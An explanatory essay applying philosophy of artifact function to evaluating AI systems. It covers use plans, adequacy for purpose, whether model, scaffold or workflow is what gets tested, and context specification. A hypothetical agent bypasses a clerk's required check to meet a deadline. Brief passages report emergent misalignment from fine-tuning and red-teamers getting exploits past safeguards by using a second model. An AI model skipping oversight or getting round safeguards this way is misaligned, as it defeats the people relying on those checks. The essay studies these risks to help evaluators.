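Most users believe a thing has a function because its designer says so. *Knowledge of artefact functions* (2006) points out that designers who pass on this knowledge also tell users how they ought to use the thing. Use can therefore be judged by two standards. It is rational when the plan suits the goal, and proper when it follows a plan that recognised designers have established. Vermaas and Houkes report that the noise of a blow-dryer can soothe a baby, so using it for that purpose is rational, though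 probably improper. Using it to dry one's hair in the shower is both improper and irrational. Proper use can also fail, because designers make mistakes. An office that follows its supplier's instructions exactly may still produce Armenian letters that nobody can understand.

When users depart from a plan, the remedy depends on why they do so. Vermaas and Houkes give the example of British doors, where the words "push" and "pull" help people who are trying to open them correctly, while a mechanical closer shuts the door for people who would leave it open. A clerk at the benefits office who doesn't realise that deadlines need checking needs clearer instructions. If the clerk knows this and skips the check anyway, clearer instructions will do little, and the office needs a program that holds each letter until somebody has confirmed the dates.

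### Adequate for whom, and when

Parker (2020), a philosopher of science, arrived at a similar structure from work on computer simulations. Scientists usually know in advance that a simulation is false in some respects, since it simplifies the world, so they learn little by testing whether it is true. In *Model Evaluation*, she proposes testing whether it is adequate for a purpose, and she intends her definitions to apply to other tools as well.

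A tool is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. A scientist who reaches the right conclusion this once has an adequate model in this sense, even if the same method would usually mislead her. A tool is adequate in a context of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. The context consists of the users, their method and the background circumstances. In rough symbols:

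Pr(purpose achieved | users U apply the tool by method W in circumstances B) ≥ t

The threshold t can be higher when more depends on success. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a set method and work in their usual circumstances, with no power cuts and a climate like today's. Their purpose is to predict whether the surge will exceed hazardous levels at particular places during a 48-hour forecast period.

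Harding and Sharadin require success only under some set of conditions, while Parker requires it in the circumstances the evaluator has specified. Her definition also counts uses in which the model never attempts the task, and success means that people achieve their purpose, which a correct output may not ensure. Parker mentions a much weaker notion, on which a tool is adequate if someone could at least sometimes achieve the purpose with it, but sets it aside as less interesting to scientists. A single impressive demonstration of an AI model is evidence of little more than this weaker kind of adequacy.

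A model can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but treated them normally when estimating some other variables. Purposes can also form a chain. In a study of the Rhine delta that Parker discusses, the practical goal was flood protection and a supply of fresh water, but the model only had to predict broadly how various policies would affect the water. Likewise, the office's translation system only has to contribute to keeping people on benefits, and the office must check the rest of the chain separately.

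### The inference, premise by premise

With a use plan and a context in place, the manager's short argument from capability to deployment can take a better form:

1. The office wants end E.
2. Normal copies of artifact type A, used by plan P in context C, bring about E reliably enough.
3. The office's situation is of type C, and its staff can and will follow P.
4. The office's own copy is normal.
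5. So the office has a reason to use A by plan P.

Hughes wrote about ordinary tools, so applying the idea to AI systems extends his account. The table applies the argument to the office's Spanish letters and gives, for each part, one change that would leave the conclusion unsupported.

| Part of the argument | The office's case | A change that breaks the argument |
|---|---|---|
| End | Claimants who read Spanish but little English know what each letter asks and by when, early enough to answer | A court asks for translations with a certified translator's signature |
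| Artifact type | The March configuration: model, prompt, glossary and privacy filter | In April the supplier switches to a cheaper model that nobody has tried on such letters |
| Use plan | A clerk compares the whole translation with the English, corrects it and posts both versions | The clerk posts translations unread |
| Context | 1,000 Spanish letters a month, from standard templates, each going out three weeks before its deadline | The letters are in Armenian, which no clerk reads |
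| Ability to follow the plan | The clerk has five minutes for each letter, or about 83 hours a month | The clerk goes on leave and nobody takes over |
| Normal copy | The office's installation performs as well as others of its type | A faulty filter removes case numbers along with names |

Some invented figures show how much depends on the plan. Suppose again that the model makes a serious mistake in 2% of letters, and that a clerk who reads a translation catches nine mistakes in ten. The office will accept serious mistakes in at most 0.5% of the letters it sends, which was the rate for human translators in the earlier example. If the clerk reads everything, the rate falls to 0.2%, or 2 letters in 1,000. If the clerk reads only a fraction r of the letters, chosen at random, the rate is:

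2% × (1 − 0.9r)

This stays within 0.5% only if r is at least five sixths. If a clerk skips a quarter of the letters, the office exceeds its limit, even though the model translates as well as before.

The changes in the table break the argument in different ways. The April model may be better than the March one, but the office has no support for premise 2 until somebody tests it. The court's request makes premise 2 false, because even a perfectly accurate model can't provide the signature. With the faulty filter, premise 2 is still true of the type, and the office only needs a repair. A manager who knows how the argument has failed knows whether to run a test, hire a translator or call the supplier.

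### When the reason loses

Even when all the premises are true, the argument provides only one reason to act, and the office may have better reasons to do something else. *Practical inference*, a formal analysis of how engineers reason from ends to means, discusses the "defeasibility" of such inferences, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion without showing any premise to be false. A valid mathematical proof, by contrast, stays valid whatever facts are added.

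Suppose the manager learns that all 1,000 Spanish letters come from the same forty templates. A human translator could translate the templates once, and a simple program could fill in the names, dates and amounts. The manager would still have a reason to use the model, because it would still work, but would have a stronger reason to use the translated templates, which would cost less and take little of a clerk's time. The 83 hours of checking also count against the model if the clerk could spend them answering claimants' calls in Spanish.

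Some considerations exclude other reasons from the comparison altogether. Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, borrows the idea of an exclusionary reason from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. This is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, whereas an ordinary reason adds weight to one side of a decision. In Raz's example, an officer orders a soldier to take a civilian's van, and the order sets aside much of what the soldier would normally consider, such as the wrongness of taking other people's property. The order isn't absolute, because the soldier may have a still higher reason to disobey. The federal rule that a qualified human translator must review critical health documents works similarly. An office covered by the rule may not skip the review to save money, however large the saving.

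Scheele uses a milder version of this idea to explain proper use. A proper function gives the people involved rights and duties without forbidding other uses. If a car fails to start, its owner can blame the manufacturer or the mechanic. Someone who stands on a swivel chair and falls off has nobody else to blame, even though people often stand on chairs. If a supplier sells the office a system for translating official letters and it translates them badly, the office can hold the supplier responsible. If staff paste the letters into a general chatbot whose maker promised nothing of the kind, the use may be just as rational, but more of the responsibility for mistakes falls on the office.

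### A use nobody designed

People often find uses for a language model that its developer never thought of. Suppose the clerks notice that the letters their translation model garbles often confuse English readers too. They start running new English drafts through the model and rewriting any that come out garbled. Philosophers who disagree about functions would describe this practice differently.

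The most common view of artifacts is that the maker's intentions settle the function. On that view, finding unclear drafts is not a function of the translator but a side effect that the clerks use. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, objects that it would take something like magic for a maker's goals to enter an inanimate object, and that many inventions were accidents, such as Teflon, which came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant. A defender can reply that once somebody noticed Teflon's uses, people made more of it on purpose, and the intentions of these later makers gave it its function. That reply doesn't extend to the clerks, because they use the translator but don't make it.

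Eaton prefers to explain an artifact's function by its selection history, as philosophers have done for hearts and wings. An artifact gets its function when people notice that one of its features works in a desirable way and reproduce the feature for that reason. The clerks' use has no such history yet. It would gain one if the supplier heard about it and kept the garbling in later versions because customers valued it. More probably, the next version will translate even confusing drafts smoothly. The clerks would then lose their method, and on Eaton's account they could not call this a malfunction.

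On Robert Cummins's causal-role theory, a thing's function is roughly what it contributes to a system that contains it. The garbling contributes to the office's procedure for writing clear letters, so finding unclear drafts is a function from the first day. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, object that artifacts make many contributions that are not functions. They also object that if a broken thing no longer makes its contribution, the theory gives no ground for saying that it still has the function but fails to perform it.

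Houkes and Vermaas combine elements of all three views. They use "designer" broadly enough to include someone who uses a telephone to listen in on a sleeping child. A clerk who works out the drafting check, has good grounds for it and explains it to colleagues has designed a use plan, and the translator has the function relative to that plan.

The clerks' colleagues, however, mainly need to know whether the check works. Kroes distinguishes assigning a function to a thing, which people do by using it for something, from ascribing one, which they do by stating that the thing is for something. Only an ascription can be false, because an assignment is an act. The clerks assigned the translator its new function on the day they began using it as a check. Anyone who recommends the practice to another office is ascribing that function and needs evidence for the claim. If the model garbles 30% of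 unclear drafts and 25% of clear ones, the check is nearly useless on every theory of function.

### Where AI models strain the account

Vermaas and Houkes acknowledged in 2003 that their analysis seemed less suitable for software, because software designers may focus on describing something that performs a function and give less attention to plans. Houkes and Vermaas later wrote that as mobile phones and organisers gained features, these devices either played a part in many definite plans or had no clear plan at all. This is even more true of a general-purpose model, whose usual interface is an empty text box. Vermaas and Houkes use the term "use cues" for hints about how to use an object, such as those a door handle gives. The text box shows people that they can type, but not which requests the model handles badly or which parts of an answer to check.

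Whoever writes the procedure for the benefits office therefore completes a design that the developer left open. Vermaas and Houkes distinguish professional redesign, which rests on technical knowledge and systematic experience of the artifact, from innovative use, which rests on everyday knowledge. A manager who tries a chatbot on ten letters and then instructs the whole staff to use it is giving them a plan based only on everyday knowledge. Such knowledge may be enough for drafting a party invitation, but it is not enough for letters that set appeal deadlines.

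The distance between makers and users also creates a problem for Parker's approach. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbe research to argue that adequacy for purpose may not be a good tool for evaluating the result when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. AI developers are in a similar position, because they finish training a model before most of its users have decided what to do with it. They can't test it for purposes they haven't heard of, but they can report how and under what conditions it fails, and let someone with a specific purpose judge whether it is adequate.

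"Normal token" is also harder to apply to AI models. Two hammers from one factory differ slightly, and one may have a loose head. Two copies of a model have the same parameters, but a single copy can give different answers to the same request. It makes more sense to treat each installed configuration as a token than each answer, because otherwise every mistranslation would be a malfunction and expected errors could not be distinguished from breakdowns. A damaged file or a filter that removes case numbers is then a malfunction, while a mistake that every installation makes at the same rate is a weakness of the type. Under Hughes's definition, such a shared weakness is not a malfunction. Houkes and Vermaas's account accommodates it more easily, since people can follow a designer's plan correctly and fail because the designer made a mistake.

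Agents create a further difficulty, because a use plan is a series of actions by the user. A clerk using a plain translator decides what to translate, when to check the translation and whether to post it. If the office instead gives an agent a goal, the agent works out many of the steps itself, perhaps differently each time. It may also take over the last steps in Vermaas and Houkes's reconstruction, comparing the outcome with the goal and deciding whether the job is finished. To support Premise 2, the office would then need evidence about the whole range of plans the agent might follow with its letters, rather than about one known plan.

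The office can narrow that range. Suppose it tells an agent to clear a backlog of 300 untranslated letters by Friday, and by Thursday the clerk has read only 200. An agent with access to the post might meet the deadline by sending the other 100 without the clerk's check. If only the clerk can release a letter, the agent can still choose the order of its work, but every plan open to it includes the check that the office's argument depends on.

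## Which thing the claim is about: model, fine-tuned model, agent or workflow

If the benefits office's supplier says "it can translate official letters", "it" could mean the trained network, the network after extra training on old letters, the March configuration with its glossary and filter, an agent that finds and queues the letters, or the whole workflow, including the clerk. One of these may pass a test that another would fail, so the office can treat a result about one as evidence about another only if it has some reason to expect the result to hold for both.

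### From the parameters to the workflow

The smallest thing a claim can be about is the network itself, and Harding and Sharadin count only this as the model. The network takes a list of word fragments and scores every fragment in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next, but it doesn't produce text on its own. A test of its translations therefore also tests the tokenizer, which converts between text and fragments, and the method for picking a fragment from the scores. Either could cause a bad result.

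Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model. They see no difference in kind between tuning an existing network and training a new one that starts from the old one's parameters. Results for one model can still be evidence about the other. If very little extra training makes a network translate Armenian well, this is indirect evidence that the original could already do so and that nobody had found the right prompt. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing the extra training needs might measure how hard an ability is to bring out. A good Spanish score for the original is a reason to expect good Spanish from the fine-tuned model, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the Armenian training may have made its Spanish worse.

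A claim may also be about a model combined with a prompt, tools and filters. A test with the tester's prompt shows what is possible, but the office's own prompt may do better or worse. An agent also has to take many steps in a row. If it has to get ten steps right, and each has a 98% chance of success independent of the others, it will finish correctly only about 82% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so the true figure could be higher, but nobody can calculate it from the score for a single step.

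Evidence about the whole workflow comes closest to what the office wants to know, but it doesn't show how well each part works. Suppose that 2 letters in every 1,000 leave the office with a serious mistake. The model may be making serious mistakes in 20 letters, of which the clerk catches 18, or in only 2, of which the clerk catches none. The office might not find out which is true until the clerk is on leave and no longer checking the letters.

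### Whatever stays fixed belongs to the model

Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention. They suggest treating a feature of the scaffold as part of the model to the extent that it is the same in every evaluation of that model, and as a background condition if evaluators vary it. Tokenizers count as background because researchers sometimes change them, and have improved results on some tasks that way. Harding and Sharadin also infer that an especially complex scaffold, such as one that chains many model calls, changes the architecture and creates a new model.

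The rule prevents people from claiming more than they have tested. If every test the office runs includes the supplier's filter, the results apply only to the model with the filter.

The rule also makes the boundary depend on who is testing. A laboratory that tries a model in ten scaffolds will treat the scaffold as background, while an office that has seen only one will treat it as part of the model. When the filter blocks a letter about a disability claim, the laboratory can say that "the model" can translate it and the office can say that it can't, and both will have applied the rule correctly. Features may also stay fixed by accident. If every published test of a model used English instructions, the rule would make English instructions part of the model, even though an office in Lisbon would probably write its own in Portuguese.

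Complexity doesn't fit well with the rest of the rule, because testers may swap a complex scaffold every week, while a one-line hidden instruction may stay in place for years. Complexity is also a poor guide to how much a scaffold matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, concludes that complexity does not predict effectiveness and that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen commands can perform nearly as well as a full framework.

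Fine-tuning causes a similar difficulty. Briefly training a model to write dates in full produces a new model, while replacing its instructions, glossary and tools may not, even if that changes the letters far more. So whether the model is new doesn't determine whether the old evidence still applies, and the effect of the change has to be measured.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers have measured the effect of scaffolds, which many call harnesses, by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) gives agents long jobs that involve several languages. *SpatialBench* (2025) has them analyse data from spatial biology, which maps molecules within tissue. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests whether agents follow conduct rules for banks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from other sources,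 including HAL, a leaderboard that tests agents on repairing software. The table shows one model from each paper.

| Source | Fixed model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PolyWorkBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% in Codex | 92.3% in Claude Code |
| *SpatialBench* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% in a basic scaffold | 61.7% in Latch's agent |
| *The Harness Is the Model* | Qwen3.8-flash-next | 82.1% when it had to search for the policy | 93.6% with a reviewer |
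| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% in HAL's generalist scaffold | 68% in SWE-agent |

In *PolyWorkBench*, a newer model did not make up for a worse scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.7% with Claude Code as its scaffold, ten points more than the newer Opus 4.8 scored with Codex.

These gaps are large, but some models' scores barely change. GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one percentage point in the same benchmark. In the banking study, four models each worked through 156 cases in each of five scaffolds. The average score across the models ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%, depending on the scaffold. The scaffold had a statistically significant effect on two models and no effect on a third. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four with a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy. Because the models'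 margins of error overlap, *The Harness Is the Model* treats this change in ranking as a warning against testing in a single scaffold.

Small tests can make scaffolds look more important than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop. GPT-4o's score changed by 0.267 (four tasks) across scaffolds. Chance variation between runs was about 0.133 (two tasks), so luck may explain a good part of the difference. The HAL gaps are much bigger, but different teams with different budgets built those scaffolds, and we cannot tell from the scores which component caused the gaps.

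Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks an agent completes without changing how many. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found this pattern, and also measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another (higher values mean closer agreement), though the second estimate is very uncertain. At the benefits office, an agent might handle 98% of letters correctly with either of two scaffolds, but fail on appeals with one and on changes of address with the other. The mistakes on appeals would do more harm.

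*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, sets out a way to divide up the variation:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + variation between runs

The model effect is a model's average over all the scaffolds, minus the overall average. The scaffold effect is a scaffold's average over all the models, minus the overall average. The interaction accounts for a scaffold suiting one model better than another. In the invented example below, scores are percentages of letters translated without a serious mistake, and repeated runs give identical results.

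| | Supplier's scaffold | Office's scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94 | 78 | 86 |
| Model B | 84 | 80 | 82 |
| Average | 89 | 79 | 84 |

The model effects are ±2, the scaffold effects ±5, and the interactions ±3. Squaring these and summing over the four cells gives 16, 100 and 36. The "harness share" is the fraction of the total from the scaffold and the interaction, (100 + 36) / 152, or about 89%. Model A is better on average, but Model B is the better choice for the office if it uses its own scaffold.

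The choice of model still matters. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the share of software problems solved from 49.0% to 73.2%. Scores from other people's scaffolds are a sensible way to choose which models to try. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model in several scaffolds when the claim is about the model, and treating the scaffold as part of what is tested when the claim is about the system people will use. This amounts to Harding and Sharadin's rule, with what to hold fixed depending on the purpose of the test.

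### Extra training and quiet updates

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Work that Harding and Sharadin cite shows that fine-tuning can also unintentionally undo safety training.

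Any errors from the office's own fine-tuning would probably be more mundane. If all the old letters contain a telephone number the office no longer uses, the fine-tuned model may add that number to translations of letters that don't include it. A test of translation quality could miss this, because the sentence containing the number would be good Spanish.

Suppliers can also change a system without changing its name. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%. Anyone who had tested the product on biology in July then had results for a system that no longer existed. Anthropic announced that change, but users sometimes have to work out for themselves what has changed. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that many users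 thought Fable 5 had become less capable in July. It says an outside tester found that the parameters were the same and that a classifier, a program that sorts requests, was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

An update can also break a workflow without reducing the model's ability. In 2023, GPT-4's score on a coding task fell between versions. Chen and colleagues, whom Harding and Sharadin cite, traced the drop to a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the scoring rule counted as failure. The model had not become worse at the task, but the change was still a real problem for a customer whose software expected the old format. A benefits office whose program pastes translations into a template could have the same trouble, even if the model translates as well as before.

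### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are a test case for how much it matters which thing a claim is about. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), says the only difference is that Mythos, the restricted version, has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

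The claim "the model can write a working exploit" (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) could be about the parameters or about what a customer can get. If it is about the parameters, it must be true of both Mythos and Fable or of neither. If it is about what a customer can get, it may be true of Mythos but false of Fable, because Fable's safeguards mask the ability. A security team that read about the model's skill and then bought Fable could be disappointed even if everything it was told about the model was true.

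"Fable" also refers to more than one network, because another model may answer a request that the safeguards stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in tests of the previous pair, requests blocked for cybersecurity reasons went to Claude Opus 4.8 and those blocked for biology went to Claude Opus 5. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. If they intervened for 1% of the benefits office's 4,000 monthly letters, perhaps those asking for medical evidence, another model would translate 40 letters a month. The office's test of Fable would cover those letters only if its sample included similar ones.

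The safeguards also affected scores on ordinary technical work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo quotes Anthropic, which attributes the gap to tasks where its cyber safeguards intervened, and points out that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance alone could nearly account for the gap. Anthropic's explanation is stronger evidence of the safeguards' effect than the scores themselves, because the company could see which tasks the safeguards had interrupted.

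Evidence that Mythos is safe doesn't always apply to Fable, even though Fable has more safeguards. In Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, Fable 5.1 with its fallback models did slightly worse on several measures than Mythos 5.1 without them, because the fallback models complied with some requests that Mythos would have refused. The fallback models are also less capable of giving serious help with anything dangerous, so the public may still be safer with Fable. In one set of simulated attacks that paddo describes, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through a fallback model, and none of the 2,826 answers from Fable's own network was a success for the attacker.

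Even a claim about a whole product can be too narrow. According to paddo, testers from Trajectory Labs worked for 74 hours and sent 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they got four by also using a second, weaker model. For someone deciding whether the public should have access, what a person can produce with Fable 5.1 and another model matters more than what Fable 5.1 will produce alone.

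Developers therefore need evidence about more than one configuration. Results for the model without safeguards show what could happen if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the parameters, while results for Fable show what ordinary customers will get. Anthropic chooses the configuration that suits each test's purpose and states which one it used. It tests Mythos 5.1 without safeguards to measure underlying capability, but the Mythos that approved customers receive still has some safeguards, so the published scores may not describe even their version.

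### Sameness in philosophy and law

Anyone with two parameter files can compare them bit by bit, but buyers and regulators usually care about a looser kind of sameness. Many philosophers have doubted that artifacts have clear identity conditions, since people can replace an artifact's parts one at a time. Carrara and Vermaas proposed in 2009 that an artifact's identity depends on its function, the principle by which its parts work together, and a normal arrangement of those parts. On this view, two aeroplanes can count as the same artifact even if they are made of different materials.

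Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, adapts this account to AI, where retraining regularly changes a system's make-up. On this view an AI system remains the same system as long as it keeps three things:

- its technical function, such as translating letters
- its trustworthiness profile, which is the list of requirements it must meet, such as accuracy and privacy
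- its trustworthiness level, which is how well it meets them

If the benefits office's supplier replaces the network in April, and the new one does the same job to the same standard under the same requirements, the office still has the same system but, on Harding and Sharadin's account, a new model. Both descriptions can be right because one is about the system and the other is about the model.

Ferrario's account is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a certificate should remain valid, but less useful to an office that hopes to avoid a new test. The office can't infer from the system being the same that its error rate will be the same, because it would have to measure the error rate to find out whether the system is the same.

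Gradual change is a further problem. The 2025 paper asks for "compatible" levels of trustworthiness. Suppose a system makes serious mistakes in 2% of letters in January, and the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points each month. Each month's level may be compatible with the one before, yet by December the rate is 4.2%. Identity can't work like this, because if each month's system is the same as the next month's, January's must be the same as December's. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) asks for the same level instead. This avoids the problem, but it means that even a tiny decline ends the system's existence. In practice, the office can compare each version with the last one that passed a full test, not just with last month's.

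The 2026 paper is about the EU AI Act, which sets rules on such matters for "high-risk" systems. A provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, monitor it afterwards, and assess it again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects either compliance or the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. If another company makes a substantial modification, it takes on the provider's duties.

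Ferrario illustrates the difficulty with the example of a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The system's accuracy remains stable, but clinicians find the explanations have become useless for talking to families. The provider insists it is the same system, and many clinicians want a full reassessment. Ferrario's criteria support the clinicians unless the provider specified the changes beforehand. The case also shows why a single stable metric is weak evidence that nothing important has changed.

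The Act gives less guidance on whether two coexisting systems count as the same system. In another of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers two airports face-recognition systems with the same underlying models and accuracy, but one is faster and costs much more. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test for such cases and largely leaves them to rules for particular sectors. If the systems are the same, an authority can use evidence about one when assessing the other.

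For general-purpose models, the Act's duties on providers have applied since August 2025. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if, roughly, it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. This is a reasonable way to spare small firms from documenting a model they didn't build, but it's a poor guide to when behaviour has changed, since fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples would fall far below the threshold.

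### Which changes call for fresh evidence

A workable rule is that if a change could undermine a premise in the argument for using the system, the office needs new evidence for that premise, unless earlier tests varied the same feature and found that it made little difference. For example, an office that tried six wordings of its prompt and got similar results doesn't need to test a similar seventh.

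| Change | What the old evidence still supports | Fresh evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier moves the same configuration to faster machines | Nearly everything | A quick check of speed and format |
| The office revises its glossary | The choice of model | Results on letters that contain the revised terms, and a few that don't |
| The supplier adds a filter | The quality of translations that pass through it | How many letters it blocks, alters or sends to another model |
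| The supplier fine-tunes or replaces the model | An expectation about quality | A full test, including things the training was not meant to change |
| A plain translator becomes an agent | The accuracy of single translations | Trials of complete jobs, without access to the post |
| A new clerk takes over | The configuration's error rate | How many deliberately planted mistakes the clerk catches |

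To apply the rule, the office needs a record of what it tested. Carro and colleagues would include easily forgotten details, such as whether the testers used a chat assistant or connected directly to the model.

An office may object that all this takes too much staff time. Suppose the supplier makes 40 changes a year and a full test requires a clerk to check 500 translations at five minutes each. Each test would take nearly 42 hours, so testing after every change would take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly a full-time job.

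Most changes don't need a full test, however. A program can check dates, amounts and case numbers after each of the 40 changes. If ten of the changes could affect the wording, the clerk can read 60 letters after each of those, and if two of the ten bring in a new model, the clerk can also do a full test of those two. This comes to about 133 hours. But with smaller samples, the office can reliably detect only large increases in mistakes. Suppose the usual rate of serious mistakes is 2% and the office investigates whenever it finds four or more in 60 letters. If the rate hasn't changed, it will investigate needlessly about 3% of the time. If the rate rises to 10%, it will notice about 86% of the time, but if the rate doubles to 4%, it will notice only about 22% of the time.

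The office can also reduce the number of changes by asking the supplier to keep it on one version and deliver updates together every three months. It will then wait longer for improvements and may need an exception for urgent security repairs. Offices that use the same configuration can share the cost of testing it if their letters are also similar. Since a supplier may change something without telling anyone, the office should run its 60 letters on a regular schedule.

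Some offices can't afford even that. Cost is a good reason to skip the test, but it doesn't make results for the March configuration apply to the April one. These offices can still have a clerk read every letter before it goes out, since a careful reader can catch mistakes whichever version made them.

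## Specifying the setting and the intended use

Even when the benefits office knows exactly which configuration it is testing, it still has to decide which use to test it for. "The system translates our letters" could mean Spanish letters that a clerk checks or Armenian letters that nobody checks. The office has to make the claim specific enough that some test results would count against it.

### What a testable statement contains

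A context of use needs at least the seven parts in the table, which fills them in for the office's Spanish letters.

| Part | The office's entry | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Two clerks who read Spanish well and have passed a check on planted mistakes | A temporary worker logs in |
| Cases | Admitted: the forty standard letters, in Spanish. Excluded: individually written letters, medical evidence, other languages | A letter that matches no template enters the queue |
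| Tools and data | The March configuration can read the letter and the glossary, but not the case files, and it cannot send post | The access log records an opened case file |
| Check | A clerk compares every translation with the English before posting it | A letter goes out without a clerk's approval |
| Failure | A posted letter gives a wrong date, amount or case number, or misstates what the claimant must do. The limit is 5 letters in 1,000 | A second translator finds a higher rate in a sample of posted letters |
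| After a failure | The office sends a correction within two working days, extends the deadline and stops using that template until somebody has found the cause | A claimant loses money through a mistake the office already knew about |
| Duration | Until September 30, or until the supplier changes the configuration or the law changes the letters | The office is still using the system in October without a review |

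The entry on failure needs a unit as well as a limit. If the limit is five bad letters in 1,000 and mistakes are independent, a claimant who receives six letters a year has about a 3% chance of getting at least one bad one. An office more concerned with how many people are affected than with how many letters are wrong might set the limit per claimant.

The number of failures an office can tolerate also depends on how soon it corrects them. A claimant who is given a wrong deadline loses nothing if the office sends a second letter with the right one within two days, but may lose months of benefits if nobody notices the error until the deadline has passed.

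### Labels that are too coarse

Labels such as "customer service" and "medical questions" leave nearly all the details of the setting and use unspecified. Suppose a shop's chatbot gets 10,000 messages a month. 9,000 are about opening hours and deliveries, and it answers 99% of them correctly. The other 1,000 are refund disputes, and it gets 60% of those right. Its overall score for customer service is 95.1%, which doesn't reflect its accuracy on either kind of message. Handling refunds also requires giving the chatbot power over the shop's money.

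A category of use, such as medical questions, needs splitting when its parts differ in how often the model fails, how much harm a failure does or who could catch it. A pharmacist who asks for the maximum adult dose of a common drug can check the answer in a reference book. A parent who asks at two in the morning whether to take a feverish baby to hospital may leave out the most important symptom and have nobody to check the answer.

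### Turning concerns into things to measure

The people who know most about a setting often express what matters as a worry. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe a way to turn such worries into "constructs", which are named and defined properties, behaviours or outcomes that an evaluator can look for. The process, which they call context specification, goes roughly as follows:

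1. Gather the background: who is involved, what the tool is for, how people might foreseeably vary its use, and which rules and constraints apply.
2. Ask the people who will choose, use, oversee or be affected by the tool what matters to them.
3. Group their answers and define a construct for each main concern.
4. Describe how the system could bring about the outcome people hope for or fear, and what evidence would reveal it.
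5. Record all this in a short "Context Brief", together with what remains uncertain and which decisions the evidence will inform.

A language model can help with the second step by summarising policies and suggesting topics. Holmes and colleagues expect that talking to people will usually be the only way to find out about informal workarounds and time pressure.

In one example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees wants software to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs as operations controllers. Recruiters can also question a chatbot about the candidates. Managers ask whether employees will rely on the tool too much and lose critical skills, a concern expressed as the construct "over-reliance". According to the brief, recruiters with too many applications and too little time might simply accept the top-ranked candidates, and the chatbot's summaries might influence what they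 think of a candidate before they read the application. The operator therefore needs to know how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary or the application first, none of which it can learn by testing the ranking software alone.

Context specification stops before the final measurements. To make them, the operator could place 20 strong applications near the bottom of the list and count how many the recruiters pick out on a quiet day and on a busy one. If they pick out 16 on the quiet day and 5 on the busy one, the operator has evidence that time pressure makes over-reliance worse.

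*CIRCLE*, which shares several authors with the paper on context specification, makes this process the first of six stages. Its running example is a school system where people fear that teachers and pupils will defer too much to a chatbot.

| Stage | What happens in the school example |
|---|---|
| Contextualize | Schools and communities state their concerns, and evaluators define "over-reliance" |
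| Identify | Evaluators design scenarios in which teachers might stop reviewing the chatbot's material |
| Represent | Teachers from different schools, with varied experience of AI, try the system |
| Compare | Evaluators count how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes, and compare the trials with automated tests |
| Learn | Participants help interpret the findings, and evaluators explain them in plain language |
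| Extend | Districts and schools keep watching for changes in use and in learning |

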